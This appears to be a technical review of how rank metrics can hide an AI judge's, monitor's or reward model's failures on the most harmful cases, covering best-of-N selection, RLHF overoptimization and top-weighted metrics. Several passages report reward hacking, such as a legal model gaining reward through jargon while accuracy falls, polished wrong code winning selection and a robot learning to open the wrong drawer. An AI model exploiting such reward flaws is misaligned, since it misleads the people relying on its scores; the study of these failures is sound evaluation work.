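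Kappa ranked the three chatbots in the right order, so someone who used it to choose among them would have picked the one that missed the fewest emergencies. But a patient could not have told from that chatbot's kappa of 0.92 that it underrated one emergency in twelve.

### Judges that did best at the extremes

Claude Opus 4.1, the best judge for the *Bloom* tool, had a rho of 0.86 with human labels on 40 transcripts. Gupta and colleagues chose the transcripts from across the whole range of scores, so the sample did not consist mostly of harmless cases.

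Gupta and colleagues then sorted the scores into low (1–3), medium (4–6) and high (7–10), and compared the judge's groups with their own. They report that the two agreed most consistently in the low and high groups. They also examined the few transcripts that one side had scored low and the other high, and found no systematic error. Some of those transcripts were full of technical jargon, and others showed behavior that a reader could interpret either way.

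The rho of 0.86 could not have established this by itself. A judge that put 39 of 40 transcripts in the right order but placed the most harmful one at the harmless end would still have a rho of 0.85, even though the situation would be very different for anyone relying on the judge.

*Bloom* scores how strongly a behavior appears rather than how much harm it does. A transcript full of flattery can score 10, while one with a brief but dangerous act of sabotage can score lower. Good agreement at the top of this scale is therefore evidence that the judge recognizes clear cases of a behavior, which is easier than ranking the worst harms.

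Some of the better agreement at the extremes also comes from the grouping itself. An error can move a medium score into the group above or below, but it can move a low or high score out of its group in only one direction. Suppose a judge is equally noisy at every score, missing the human score by −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2 points with equal probability, except that it can't go below 1 or above 10. If the human scores are spread evenly, this judge will still appear better at the extremes, choosing the right group for 80% of the low transcripts, 60% of the medium ones and 85% of the high ones.

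The finding is still useful because *Bloom*'s users mainly need the judge to put transcripts on the correct side of the cutoff at 7, and agreement by group measures something close to this. But it provides little evidence of whether the judge can tell a 7 from a 10.

Judges also differ in how consistently they score transcripts at the top of the scale. Gupta and colleagues had several judges score each of 50 transcripts five times. Claude models, Sonnet 4 in particular, gave nearly the same score each time. GPT-5's scores varied much more, especially on transcripts with high average scores, where a change of a point or two can move a transcript across the threshold. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and released *Bloom*, reports a rho of 0.47 between GPT-5 and the human labels, so in this case the coefficient and the inconsistency at the top of the scale both count against GPT-5.

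*Epistemic Policy Divergence in Multi-Turn LLM Contamination* (2026) found a similar pattern on a five-point severity scale. A human reviewer checked 120 labels and changed 16. Agreement was 98% at the lowest level and 97% at the highest, but the reviewer changed 15 of the 19 labels at level 4, raising eight of them to level 5, the most severe. Unweighted kappa was 0.80. Quadratically weighted kappa, which penalizes each disagreement by the square of its size, was 0.97 because nearly all the mistakes were off by one level.

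According to the paper, agreement at the two ends of the scale inflates kappa, and the scale is reliable for telling extreme cases from others but not for making fine distinctions. Whether this is good enough depends on which levels lead to different decisions. If a model is withdrawn at level 5 but only watched at level 4, confusing the two levels matters a great deal.

A judge can also identify the worst cases for reasons that people don't share. In *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), 50 people checked an AI judge's scores on 50 scenarios, eight of which the judge had scored as clear failures. The judge's scores correlated with theirs (rho = 0.75). The researchers also used F1 to compare the criteria that the judge and the people chose to justify each score. F1 is 1 when two selections match exactly and 0 when they share nothing. It was 0.69 for the reasons to pass a response but only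 0.11 for the reasons to fail one.

The 0.11 is a rough figure because there are so few clear failures. If it holds up, it is a reason for caution about new cases. A judge that marks down dangerous answers for their rude tone will agree with people on those answers, but it will rate a polite dangerous answer too highly.

### Inspecting the tail

A judge with a rank agreement coefficient of about 0.9 may miss every case at the top level of harm, or it may be most reliable at the extremes. To find out which, an evaluator has to look directly at how it rates the most harmful cases.

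The simplest check is to list the items that people judged most harmful, with the model's rank for each. For the tail-blind model, those ranks would be 991 to 1,000, which shows the problem without a statistic. For a longer tail, the evaluator can report how many of the people's worst items are in the model's worst 1% and how many are in its worst 5%. The difference between the two counts is the number of near misses, which a longer review list would catch, as opposed to items that the model rates as safe.

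This check has to start from the human ordering, because a harmful item that the model put at the safe end won't be among the items it flagged. Reviewing only the flagged items is a common shortcut that leaves people with fewer items to judge. It shows how many of the flags are false alarms, but it can't reveal the harmful items that the model missed.

Scoring the three groups of pairs separately also helps, as it does with tied items. For most safety purposes, the tau between the tail and the rest matters most, since it shows whether the model separates the worst items from ordinary ones. It was −1 for the tail-blind model and 1 for the noisy one, even though the tail-blind model had the higher overall score.

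A low correlation within the tail is harder to interpret because the items there are all similarly harmful, so the same amount of noise reorders them more easily. If scores are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.9 over all 1,000 items, the correlation among the 100 that people judge worst is only about 0.65, even though the model is no noisier there than elsewhere. An evaluator should compare the tail correlation with the one that uniform noise would produce. A reliable estimate also needs enough items, and a later section considers how many.

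Finally, someone should read the worst errors and look for a shared cause. The large disagreements that Gupta and colleagues examined had various causes, and such errors partly cancel out when several judges score the same transcript. But the three judges in Owiredu-Ashley's study all made the same mistake on the same kind of record, so averaging their grades would have left every level 6 record at level 4.

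## What happens when the ranking is used to choose or train behaviour?

Developers use reward models to choose a system's outputs and to train it, and both uses change which ranking errors matter. In *best-of-N*, a language model writes N responses to the same prompt, and the system returns the one that the reward model scores highest. Users won't see a harmful response that is scored second-lowest when it should have been lowest, but they will receive one that is scored highest.

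The tail-blind model from the previous section rated the worst 1% of items as the safest and still had a tau of 0.96. If it were used as a reward model, it would give its highest scores to the most harmful responses. A model that instead gave its lowest scores to the best 1% of responses and ordered the rest correctly would also have a tau of 0.96, but it would only miss a few excellent responses.

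### The best-of-N identity

A response's quantile *u* is the share of a language model's possible responses to a prompt that the reward model scores lower. If there are no ties, randomly drawn responses have quantiles spread evenly between 0 and 1. Q(*u*) is the mean true value of the responses at quantile *u*. If the reward model orders responses well, Q(*u*) rises with *u*.

A response at quantile *u* wins only if the other N − 1 responses all score lower, which has probability *u*^(N−1). Any of the N responses could be the winner, so the winner's quantile has density N*u*^(N−1). Averaging the true value over that density gives the expected true value of the response that the user receives:

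V(N) = ∫₀¹ Q(*u*) N*u*^(N−1) d*u*

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) starts from this identity and studies when a larger N makes the chosen responses worse. As N grows, the density concentrates near *u* = 1. The chosen response comes from the top 1% of scores with probability 1 − 0.99^N, which is 47% at N = 64.

The table shows the formula's results for the two models above, assuming the responses' true values are evenly spaced from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best.

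| N | Selections from the top 1% of scores | Mean true value if the worst 1% score highest | Mean true value if the best 1% score lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 4% | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| 16 | 15% | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| 64 | 47% | 0.52 | 0.97 |
| 256 | 92% | 0.08 | 0.99 |

The tail-blind model is useful for small N. The true value of its choices peaks at 0.82 around N = 9, so a developer who tried just a few values of N might see only improvement. At N = 64 the choices are barely better than random, and at N = 256 they are far worse.

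The formula uses only the order of the responses, as a rank metric does. Tau and pairwise accuracy therefore measure something relevant to best-of-N, but they weight every pair equally. Best-of-N also requires the correct order among responses to the same prompt, which agreement pooled across prompts may not show.

A second formula gives the value of drawing one more response:

V(N + 1) − V(N) = ∫ *u*^N (1 − *u*) dQ(*u*)

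The extra response changes the outcome only if it beats the current best. The weight *u*^N (1 − *u*) is the probability that the current best lies below *u* and the extra response lies above it, and it is largest at *u* = N/(N + 1). So V can fall only if Q falls somewhere. A fault confined to the top share δ of scores has little effect until N approaches 1/δ, so a fault in the top 0.1% has little effect at N = 32 but can dominate at N = 3,000. Gui and colleagues prove that no test with a finite number of responses per prompt can rule out a decline at larger N.

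### How the size of errors matters

A very high score can mean that a response is very good, or that the reward model made a large error in its favor. Which explanation is likelier depends on how common large errors are. Gui and colleagues treat the score as the true reward plus an independent error, with the true reward limited to a fixed range, and derive what happens as N grows without limit:

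- With Gaussian errors, which follow a bell curve, very large errors are so rare that an extreme score is strong evidence of a good response. Best-of-N keeps improving toward the best possible reward.
- With Laplace errors, whose tails shrink exponentially, an extreme score is only moderate evidence. The true reward levels off above the average but below the maximum.
- With heavy-tailed errors, such as those from Student's *t* distribution, large errors are common enough to explain almost any extreme score. The true reward eventually falls back to what random selection would give.

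A small case shows the difference. Suppose half of all responses are good, with a true reward of 1, and half are bad, with a true reward of 0. Each kind of error has a scale of 1, and the *t* distribution has three degrees of freedom. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that a response with a given score is good:

| Score | Gaussian errors | Laplace errors | Student's *t* errors |
|---|---|---|---|
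| 3 | 92% | 73% | 75% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 68% |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 73% | 60% |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | 73% | 51% |

With the *t* errors, the best choice is N = 11, and drawing more responses makes the result worse.

A higher overall correlation between score and true reward delays this decline but does not prevent it. In simulations with very heavy tails (2.5 degrees of freedom), raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the peak from N = 12 to N = 32. It also reduced the later loss from 0.50 to 0.30, on a scale where true rewards ran from −1.73 to 1.73.

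Even Gaussian errors can make the true reward fall as N grows if their size depends on how good a response is. If the errors are largest for the best responses, best-of-N still approaches the best possible reward. But if they are largest for the worst responses, those responses get extremely high scores most often, and best-of-N can end up below random selection. In one such simulation, the true reward peaked at N = 32 and then fell by 0.60, although the reward model's rank accuracy was 0.828. This case is the most worrying for tests of values, because reward models have probably been given few examples of the most harmful behavior, and their scores for it may vary most.

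### Six failures, all in code

Gui and colleagues tested how often the top scores are wrong in practice, using a public collection of responses on five tasks: competition mathematics, graduate-level science, general knowledge, programming and following instructions. Four language models had written 32 responses to each prompt. Thirteen reward models scored the responses, giving 65 combinations of task and reward model. True value here meant whether a response was correct.

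For each combination, the researchers computed a *tail statistic*. They took the share of correct answers among the four highest-scoring responses to a prompt, subtracted the share among all 32 responses, and averaged the difference over prompts. A negative value means that the four highest-scoring responses are correct less often, on average, than responses picked at random.

The statistic was negative for six combinations, all in programming. From N = 1 to N = 32, the accuracy of the selected responses fell by 16.5 percentage points with Starling-7B and 17.1 points with InternLM2-7B. With Eurus-7B, a second response helped slightly, but accuracy then fell by 5.9 points as N rose to 32. The wrong programs with high scores looked polished. They were about 13% longer than other wrong programs and more likely to include a documentation string and an explanation outside the code.

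The results also depended on which language model wrote the code. For Eurus-7B, the tail statistic was +0.130 on programs by Llama-3-8B and −0.127 on programs by Claude 3 Haiku. A reward model that works well with one language model may therefore fail with another.

Six failures in 65 is a low rate, and these were reward models from 2024 or earlier. But wrong programs are common, so 32 responses were enough to reveal the problem. If one response in 10,000 were dangerous and the reward model scored it highest, this test would almost certainly miss it.

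### How well rank accuracy predicted the failures

Ordinary rank accuracy would also have given a developer good reason not to use these six reward models. They scored between 0.39 and 0.54 on the programming task, where guessing scores 0.5.

Gui and colleagues tested this more formally by dividing each combination's prompts into two halves. If the tail statistic was negative on one half, they capped N at the value that worked best there; otherwise they left N at 32. They then measured the effect on the other half and repeated the procedure with the halves swapped. Capping N clearly helped in nine of the 130 results, eight in programming and one in science.

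The researchers then used AUC to measure how well each statistic predicted those nine cases. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen case in which the cap helped has a higher risk reading than a randomly chosen case in which it didn't. It was 0.983 for the tail statistic and 0.972 for low rank accuracy. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.003 to 0.042, so the data don't show that the tail statistic is better. Average precision, which is more sensitive to false alarms when the event is rare, was 0.825 for the tail statistic and 0.747 for low rank accuracy, again without a clear difference. A third predictor, which used only the spread of the highest scores and ignored whether the responses were correct, had an AUC of 0.355, worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

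The result makes sense if the errors at the top are part of a general weakness. A reward model that prefers long, well-documented programs will misjudge ordinary pairs as well as the highest-scoring responses. Such a check would miss the tail-blind model's error because it is confined to 1% of responses, but none of the 65 combinations behaved like that.

Earlier work also supports rank metrics. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) trained ten reward models after reversing different shares of the preference labels. It treated each model in turn as the true standard and tested the other nine as substitutes, which gave 90 pairs. Pairwise accuracy had a Spearman correlation of 0.753 with best-of-N results.

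When the researchers sampled five responses per prompt, tau, rho and Pearson's *r* predicted the best-of-N results almost equally well (0.665, 0.664 and 0.663). Pearson's *r* therefore gained no advantage from using the size of the scores. NDCG, a top-weighted metric of the kind covered in the next section, did no better at 0.655.

The tail statistic is still useful because, unlike rank accuracy, it shows roughly which values of N are risky and can reveal a fault too small to affect the overall score. However, it requires correct labels for the highest-scoring responses, whereas a developer can compute accuracy from preference pairs alone. Low accuracy is a good reason to reject a reward model for best-of-N, but high accuracy doesn't predict what happens at large N.

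### From choosing to training

Unlike best-of-N, *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) changes the language model. The language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes responses with above-average scores more likely. Over many rounds, the language model can move toward responses it originally wrote very rarely. *Reward-model overoptimization* occurs when the reward keeps rising but the true value of the responses falls.

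*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates this with three responses. The untrained model writes the first two with probability 0.49 each and the third with probability 0.02. Their true qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward is 0.6 times the quality plus 0.4 times a spurious feature, such as a confident tone. If this feature is 1 for the third response and 0 for the others, the rewards are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64.

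On the untrained model's own responses, this reward looks good. It has a correlation of 0.82 with quality, and it orders 92% of the pairs of different responses correctly. Training that maximizes reward, with a penalty of strength λ for moving away from the original model, gives each response *z* a probability proportional to

π₀(*z*) exp(*r*(*z*)/λ)

where π₀ is the original probability and *r* the reward. A smaller λ allows more optimization.

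| Training | Probability of the third response | Mean quality |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 0.74 |
| λ = 0.1 | 9% | 0.82 |
| λ = 0.05 | 23% | 0.78 |
| λ = 0.02 | 86% | 0.47 |

Mean quality rises at first because training shifts probability from the second response to the first. It falls once the third response takes over.

Researchers have seen the same divergence in real training. *Better Call Reward* (2026) tracked a legal-reasoning model at three early checkpoints. The reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088 while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 0.500 to 0.333. By the end of training, the model's answers were longer and contained more citations and legal jargon. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), the gap between reward and true value grows predictably with the amount of optimization. The survey also reports that reward models that reason before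 scoring did better than simpler ones on validation tests, but that the advantage shrank and often reversed when developers used their scores for training.

Part of the explanation is that evaluators measure pairwise accuracy on a fixed set of responses, while training leads the language model to write responses unlike those in the set. For this reason, the review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) concludes that accuracy on held-out pairs does not guarantee good results.

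A stronger penalty for departing from the original model is a common safeguard. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that it can fail if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. If some response has an error of a million points, a model that writes it once in a million answers gains a point of average reward. The model incurs almost no penalty because it otherwise behaves like the original, and its responses are no better than before. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, relaxing the penalty lets the true value rise without limit.

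Kwa and colleagues then examined the scores of two reward models. One model, Starling-7B, scored 16,000 responses written by a language model, and its scores were close to a bell curve, which suggests light-tailed errors. But the researchers thought the errors were probably not independent of true value, so the theory's reassuring result for light-tailed errors may not apply.

### Harmful behavior that spreads without the top score

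A bad response can become more common in training if it outscores the responses it can replace, even if it doesn't have the highest score. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) showed this with a robot that had to open the middle drawer of several. The reward model Robometer scored each attempt, and training made high-scoring attempts more likely.

On the usual test, Robometer scored successful attempts above failed ones 85% of the time. But when the robot failed by opening the wrong drawer, which looked like progress, Robometer scored the success higher only 54% of the time. The overall figure hid this weakness because most failures were attempts that achieved very little, and Robometer scored successes above the other failures about 91% of the time.

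Before training, the robot succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. Training on Robometer's scores raised successes by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-drawer failures by 10.9. Training on the simulator's record of whether the task was complete raised successes by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by 1.6, a change within the margin of error. On a physical robot arm, the share of wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% before training on Robometer's scores to 24.2% after.

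Robometer scored both the right drawer and the wrong drawer well above the many attempts that achieved little, so training replaced these weak attempts with a mix of successes and wrong-drawer failures. This happened even though Robometer did not rank the wrong drawer above the right one on average. A developer who checked overall accuracy and the success rate would have seen good results on both. A reward model for values could cause the same problem if it scored a confidently harmful answer above the many clumsy or incomplete answers that a weak language model writes.

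The remedy is to score pairs in groups, as with the harmful tail in the previous section. Luo and colleagues compared the mean score of each type of failure with the mean score of the attempts it could replace, using only attempts the robot made before training. In all nine studies where they tried it, this comparison correctly predicted whether wrong-object failures would increase.

### A perfect ranking can be a poor teacher

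A reward model that orders every pair correctly can still be a bad choice for training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that such a model can train a language model arbitrarily more slowly than a reward model with very low accuracy.

The explanation is *reward variance*, which measures how far apart the scores are among responses the language model is likely to write. Suppose a reward model gives three such responses scores of 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502. Even if the order is perfect, each score is so close to the average that training hardly changes anything. The researchers proved that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to the variance to the power −1/3. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer.

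An example of the proof's inaccurate reward model is one that scores a single very good response far above all the others, which it ranks backwards. It orders almost all pairs wrongly, but training with it quickly makes the good response more likely.

Razin and colleagues ran experiments on a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, measuring true reward with the reward model ArmoRM in place of human judgment. They made a perfect ranker by moving ArmoRM's scores closer together without changing their order. They compared it with five ordinary reward models, which were 59% to 66% accurate on the language model's own responses. The perfect ranker's reward variance was 0.111, compared with 0.314 to 0.630 for the other five. True reward increased more slowly in training with the perfect ranker than with the less accurate models.

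After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in true reward had a Pearson correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the language model's own responses. The second correlation is negative partly because the researchers deliberately included a reward model that ranked perfectly but had low variance. The average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94.

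This result is about speed, and accuracy matters more as training continues. With an inaccurate reward model, the true reward stopped rising sooner and sometimes fell. Training with an accurate one also reached a given true reward with less change to the language model.

The same perfect ranker is ideal for best-of-N, because it always picks the truly best of the N responses. Squeezing the scores together makes no difference, because their order stays the same. So a developer who knows only that tau is 1 can safely use the reward model for selection, but can't tell how well it will work for training.

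### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

If some errors slow training and others don't matter, a better accuracy measure might count only the damaging ones. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyzes which responses gain probability during training and sorts errors by their effect on the average true reward.

An error is *harmful* if it gives a bad response a high score. A middling score can also do harm if the model is more likely to produce the bad response than the best one, because training may make the bad response dominant and then stall.

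A scoring error is usually *benign* if the wrong score is below the average score of the language model's responses, since training makes that response less likely anyway. In the six-act example from the first section, a reward model that misranked poisoning a town's water and burning down an empty house would do no damage in training as long as both scored far below average. Errors on responses that the language model almost never writes are also benign.

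The third kind of error is *beneficial*. Suppose the best response has a true reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8, and the rest have −1. If the mediocre response is much more likely at the start, training on the true rewards first makes it dominant and then takes a very long time to shift to the best response. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response −1, training moves directly to the best response.

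From this analysis Shang and colleagues derived *harm-aware accuracy*. Each test example has a preferred response and one or more rejected ones. Under standard accuracy, the reward model gets credit if the preferred response scores higher than every rejected one. Harm-aware accuracy also gives credit if every rejected response scores below the average for the language model's own responses to that prompt:

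HAcc = share of examples where the highest rejected score < max(preferred score, average score)

Suppose the average score is 0.5, the preferred response gets 0.2 and the rejected one gets 0.3. The order is wrong, but harm-aware accuracy does not count the mistake because training will discourage both responses. If the rejected response gets 0.6 instead, the mistake counts because training will encourage that response.

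The researchers trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models, three times per combination, and treated ArmoRM's scores as the true reward. For each language model, they computed the Spearman correlation between the reward models' accuracy and the gain in true reward. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gain better than standard accuracy did, but its correlation with the gain stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings. Weighting each example by how likely the language model was to write its responses did not consistently help.

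These correlations are much lower than the 0.610 that Wen and colleagues found between standard accuracy and the results of training. One likely reason is that Wen's ten reward models started from the same language model and differed mainly in how many labels were wrong, which accuracy measures well. Shang's thirteen were separate models that could also differ in the spread of their scores and the kinds of mistakes they made. Even in the 2024 experiments, reward models with similar accuracy could lead to quite different results.

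In harm-aware accuracy, "harmful" means harmful to the average reward, which rare catastrophes may barely change. Suppose a language model gives dangerous instructions once in 100,000 answers. If true rewards range from −1 to 1, replacing every such answer with a perfect one would raise the average by at most 0.00002. But if the model answers ten million questions a day, it gives dangerous instructions about 100 times daily.

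The proof that errors on improbable responses are benign also assumes a limited amount of training. The maximum response probability at which the guarantee holds shrinks exponentially as training gets longer. In the three-response example, training raised one response's probability from 2% to 86%. Weighting test examples by probability makes the problem harder to detect, because a pair containing a very rare catastrophic response then has almost no effect on the score. An evaluator who cares about such responses has to collect them deliberately and check whether the reward model scores them below the ordinary responses they could replace.

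## Do metrics weighted toward the top or the tails do better?

The tail-blind model, which rated the ten most harmful of 1,000 items as the safest, had a tau of 0.96 because tau counts every pair equally. An obvious remedy is a *top-weighted metric*, which gives more weight to errors near one chosen end of the list. Most of these metrics come from research on search engines, where people rarely look past the first few results. In a test of values, the end given more weight is usually the harmful one.

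Weighting metrics toward the top or the tails only partly solves the problem. Some top-weighted metrics give the tail-blind model a very low score, while others give it an even higher score than tau does. The result depends mainly on whose ranking sets the weights and how quickly the weights fall.

### Weighted tau

Vigna (2014), in *A Weighted Correlation Index for Rankings with Ties*, modified Kendall's tau by giving each pair a weight and adding up weights instead of counting pairs. Without ties, the formula is

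τ_w = (weight of concordant pairs − weight of discordant pairs) / (weight of all pairs)

Vigna prefers to weight a pair of items by 1/*a* + 1/*b*, where *a* and *b* are their positions in some chosen order. He adds the fractions because multiplying them would give a tiny weight to the pair of first and last items, even though confusing those two is a serious mistake.

For the six acts from the first section, the human order can set the weights. Each act belongs to five pairs, so the total weight is 5 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 + 1/6) = 12.25. Model A reversed the two mildest acts, a pair with a weight of 1/5 + 1/6 = 0.367, so its weighted tau is 1 − 2 × 0.367/12.25 = 0.940. Model B reversed the two worst acts, a pair with a weight of 1.5, so its weighted tau is 0.755. Both models had an ordinary tau of 0.867.

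### Average-precision correlation

Yilmaz, Aslam and Robertson (2008), in *A New Rank Correlation Coefficient for Information Retrieval*, adapted a common score for search results, called average precision, to compare two rankings. Their metric, tau-AP, goes down the list under test (here the model's) from the second position. At each position *i*, it counts how many of the *i* − 1 items above also rank above that item in the reference order. If C(*i*) is this count, then

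τ_AP = (2/(*n* − 1)) × Σ C(*i*)/(*i* − 1) − 1

with the sum running from *i* = 2 to *n*. Every position contributes equally to the sum, so an error near the top costs more because fewer comparisons share that position's weight. Model B has only one act above its second position, and that act is in the wrong place, so the position contributes 0 and tau-AP is 0.60. Model A's only error is one of the five comparisons at the last position, which contributes 4/5, and its tau-AP is 0.92.

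Tau-AP is easy to compare with tau because the two have the same expected value when errors are equally likely everywhere in the list. Tau-AP is lower when errors are more common near the top.

Yilmaz and colleagues tested tau-AP on rankings of search systems from TREC, a series of contests for such systems. One shortcut ranked the systems by judging only the first document each returned. Its tau with the official ranking was 0.733 overall, but 0.955 among the ten worst systems and −0.378 among the ten best. Its tau-AP was lower, at 0.609. Another shortcut had a tau of 0.954, well above the 0.9 that researchers often took to mean two rankings were equivalent. But the system it ranked first was actually the 11th best, and its tau-AP was 0.864.

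### Correlation of Savage scores

Ronald Iman and W. J. Conover took a different approach in 1987. Their top-down correlation replaces each position *i* with a Savage score,

S_i = 1/*i* + 1/(*i* + 1) + … + 1/*n*

and then computes Pearson's *r* on these scores. For six items the scores are 2.45, 1.45, 0.95, 0.62, 0.37 and 0.17. The first two positions are a full point apart and the last two only 0.2, and Pearson's *r* squares these gaps. Swapping the two worst acts therefore costs 25 times as much as swapping the two mildest: Model B gets 0.718 and Model A 0.989.

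As Coolen-Maturi (2015) notes in *New weighted rank correlation coefficients sensitive to agreement on top and bottom*, the lowest possible value of this coefficient is above −1. A complete reversal of the six acts gives −0.83, and a reversal of a long list gives about −0.64. A negative score therefore indicates more disagreement than a reader used to tau would assume.

### Rank-biased overlap

Sometimes people rank only the worst items, or the two lists contain different items, and a correlation over all pairs is impossible. Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), in *A Similarity Measure for Indefinite Rankings*, introduced rank-biased overlap (RBO) for such lists. It compares the top of each list at every depth *d*. If A_*d* is the share of the top *d* items that the two lists have in common, then

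RBO = (1 − *p*) × Σ *p*^(*d*−1) A_*d*

with the sum running over all depths from 1 upward. The parameter *p*, called persistence, lies between 0 and 1. One can think of a reader who goes on from each item to the next with probability *p* and so reads 1/(1 − *p*) items on average. A *p* of 0.9 corresponds to ten items and a *p* of 0.95 to twenty.

If people list only their 20 worst transcripts, the metric's terms beyond depth 20 are unknown. The free software described in *A Flexible Resource for Top-Weighted Comparisons Between Sets and Rankings* (Moffat, Mackenzie and colleagues, 2025) reports lower and upper bounds on the score, which show how much the unseen items could change it.

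RBO runs from 0 to 1 and is not a correlation, so 0.5 doesn't mean halfway between chance and perfection. It also works poorly on short, complete lists. The usual version assumes that the agreement at the last known depth continues forever, and two complete lists of the same six acts agree fully at depth 6, whatever their order. With a *p* of 0.9, completely reversing the six acts therefore still gives an RBO of 0.68.

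### The Wikipedia case

Vigna's main evidence for weighting comes from ranking about four million English Wikipedia pages by five measures of importance based on the links between them. Two of the measures, closeness and harmonic centrality, use the distance to a page from other pages, counted in clicks. Harmonic centrality adds up 1 divided by each distance, so a page scores highly if many pages can reach it quickly. Closeness is 1 divided by the sum of the distances, leaving out pages that can't reach the page being scored. A page that only one other page can reach, by a direct link, therefore gets the highest possible closeness.

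The top of the harmonic ranking of Wikipedia pages was sensible, starting with the United States, the United Kingdom and World War II. The top 20 for closeness looked almost random and included an Iranian rural district, a remix album and nine lists of members of parliament. Yet the ordinary tau between the two rankings was 0.92, the highest of any pair among the five measures. The rankings agreed almost exactly on the 89% of pages that the main body of Wikipedia can reach, and these pages outweighed the misplaced ones.

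With weights of 1/position, the figure fell to 0.28. The agreement between PageRank and a simple count of incoming links rose from 0.75 to 0.95. The two measures had nearly the same top pages, but ordinary tau had been low because they ordered millions of obscure pages differently.

The weighted version also led Vigna to a previously unknown fault in PageRank. Its value for PageRank and closeness was 0.65, which was suspiciously high given the odd pages that closeness favored. He investigated and found that PageRank also ranked pages in small, isolated groups far too highly. A top-weighted score can therefore be a useful prompt to inspect the items, even if nobody knows what value it should have.

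### Whose order sets the weights?

Every top-weighted metric depends on which items count as the top, and the people and the model may disagree about that. Vigna's formula can take its weights from any order, including a trusted ranking if there is one. Otherwise, Vigna computes the score once with each list's positions and averages the two, as he did for Wikipedia. Tau-AP in its usual form takes its weights from the list under test, which here is the model's. Savage scores and RBO treat both lists alike.

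The table compares the tail-blind model with one that makes the opposite mistake. The second model raises false alarms by rating the ten safest of the 1,000 items as the ten most harmful, but it orders the other 990 correctly.

| Metric | Ten worst items rated safest | Ten safest items rated worst |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tau | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Weighted tau, human order sets the weights | 0.21 | 0.98 |
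| Weighted tau, model's order sets the weights | 0.98 | 0.21 |
| Weighted tau, average of the two | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Tau-AP | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Correlation of Savage scores | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| RBO with *p* = 0.9 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

Weighting by the human order gives a lot of weight to harmful items that the model ranked too low, but little to harmless items that it ranked too high, because people put those near the bottom. Weighting by the model's order does the reverse. An average of the two scores reflects both mistakes but doesn't show which one the model made, so reporting the scores separately is more informative. SciPy's weighted tau function averages them by default, so an evaluator who wants weights from the human order has to request them.

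Tau-AP does worst on the tail-blind model. Its value is 0.98, higher than ordinary tau, which is usually taken to mean that the errors are mostly near the bottom and matter less. The errors are near the bottom of the model's list, because the model put the ten worst items there. Swapping the roles of the two lists helps only a little, lowering tau-AP to 0.91. The weight of a pair in tau-AP depends only on the position of its lower item, so confusing the worst item with the 900th counts for very little.

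A safety team should prefer the noisy model from the earlier section to the tail-blind model because the noisy model found all ten of the worst items. If its errors among the other 990 items are spread evenly, its weighted tau with human weights is 0.76, against 0.21 for the tail-blind model, and its RBO is above 0.85, against 0.14. But its tau-AP is 0.62, against 0.98, so tau-AP scores the wrong model higher, as ordinary tau does.

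The right choice of weights depends on the use. For a monitor that has to catch harmful transcripts, the most serious mistake is to miss one of the worst, so the weights should come from the human order. In best-of-N, only the top-scoring response matters, so the weights should come from the reward model's own order, counted from its highest-scoring response. If the tail-blind model served as the reward model, its weighted tau would be 0.21 with weights from its own order and 0.98 with weights from the human order.

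Moffat and colleagues offer *rank-biased recall* for models that flag items without ranking them. It adds up a weight of (1 − *p*)*p*^(*r*−1) for each flagged item, where *r* is the item's position in the reference ranking. The filter in the earlier section blocked 20 items but let through the ten worst, which the model had placed in positions 21 to 30, even though tau was 0.999. With a *p* of 0.9, that filter's rank-biased recall is 0.31, whereas a filter that blocked the 20 worst items would get 0.88. But the measure doesn't penalize false alarms, so a filter that blocked everything would get a perfect score.

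### How steeply should the weights fall?

Even when the human order sets the weights, the result can be almost anything. Here is the weighted tau of the tail-blind model under three rules:

| Weight of an item at position *i* | Weighted tau |
|---|---|
| 1/log₂(*i* + 1) | 0.91 |
| 1/*i* | 0.21 |
| 1/*i*² | −0.87 |

Every row compares the same two lists, but the model looks excellent under the first rule and worse than random under the last.

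Vigna found the same sensitivity on Wikipedia. Logarithmic weights changed little, lowering the correlation between harmonic centrality and closeness only from 0.92 to 0.91. With weights of 1/*i*², the incoming-link count had a correlation of 1.00 with both PageRank and harmonic centrality, so the differences between those measures disappeared. He chose 1/*i* because the sum of the weights keeps growing as the list gets longer, so lower items continue to matter. That is a sensible compromise for comparing web pages, but it doesn't show that 1/*i* is right for harms. It gives the worst item twice the weight of the second worst, whether the two are equally bad or one is a thousand times worse.

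NDCG, another top-weighted metric for search results, usually has logarithmic weights, which favor the top only mildly. This may be one reason NDCG predicted best-of-N results no better than tau did in Wen and colleagues' experiments.

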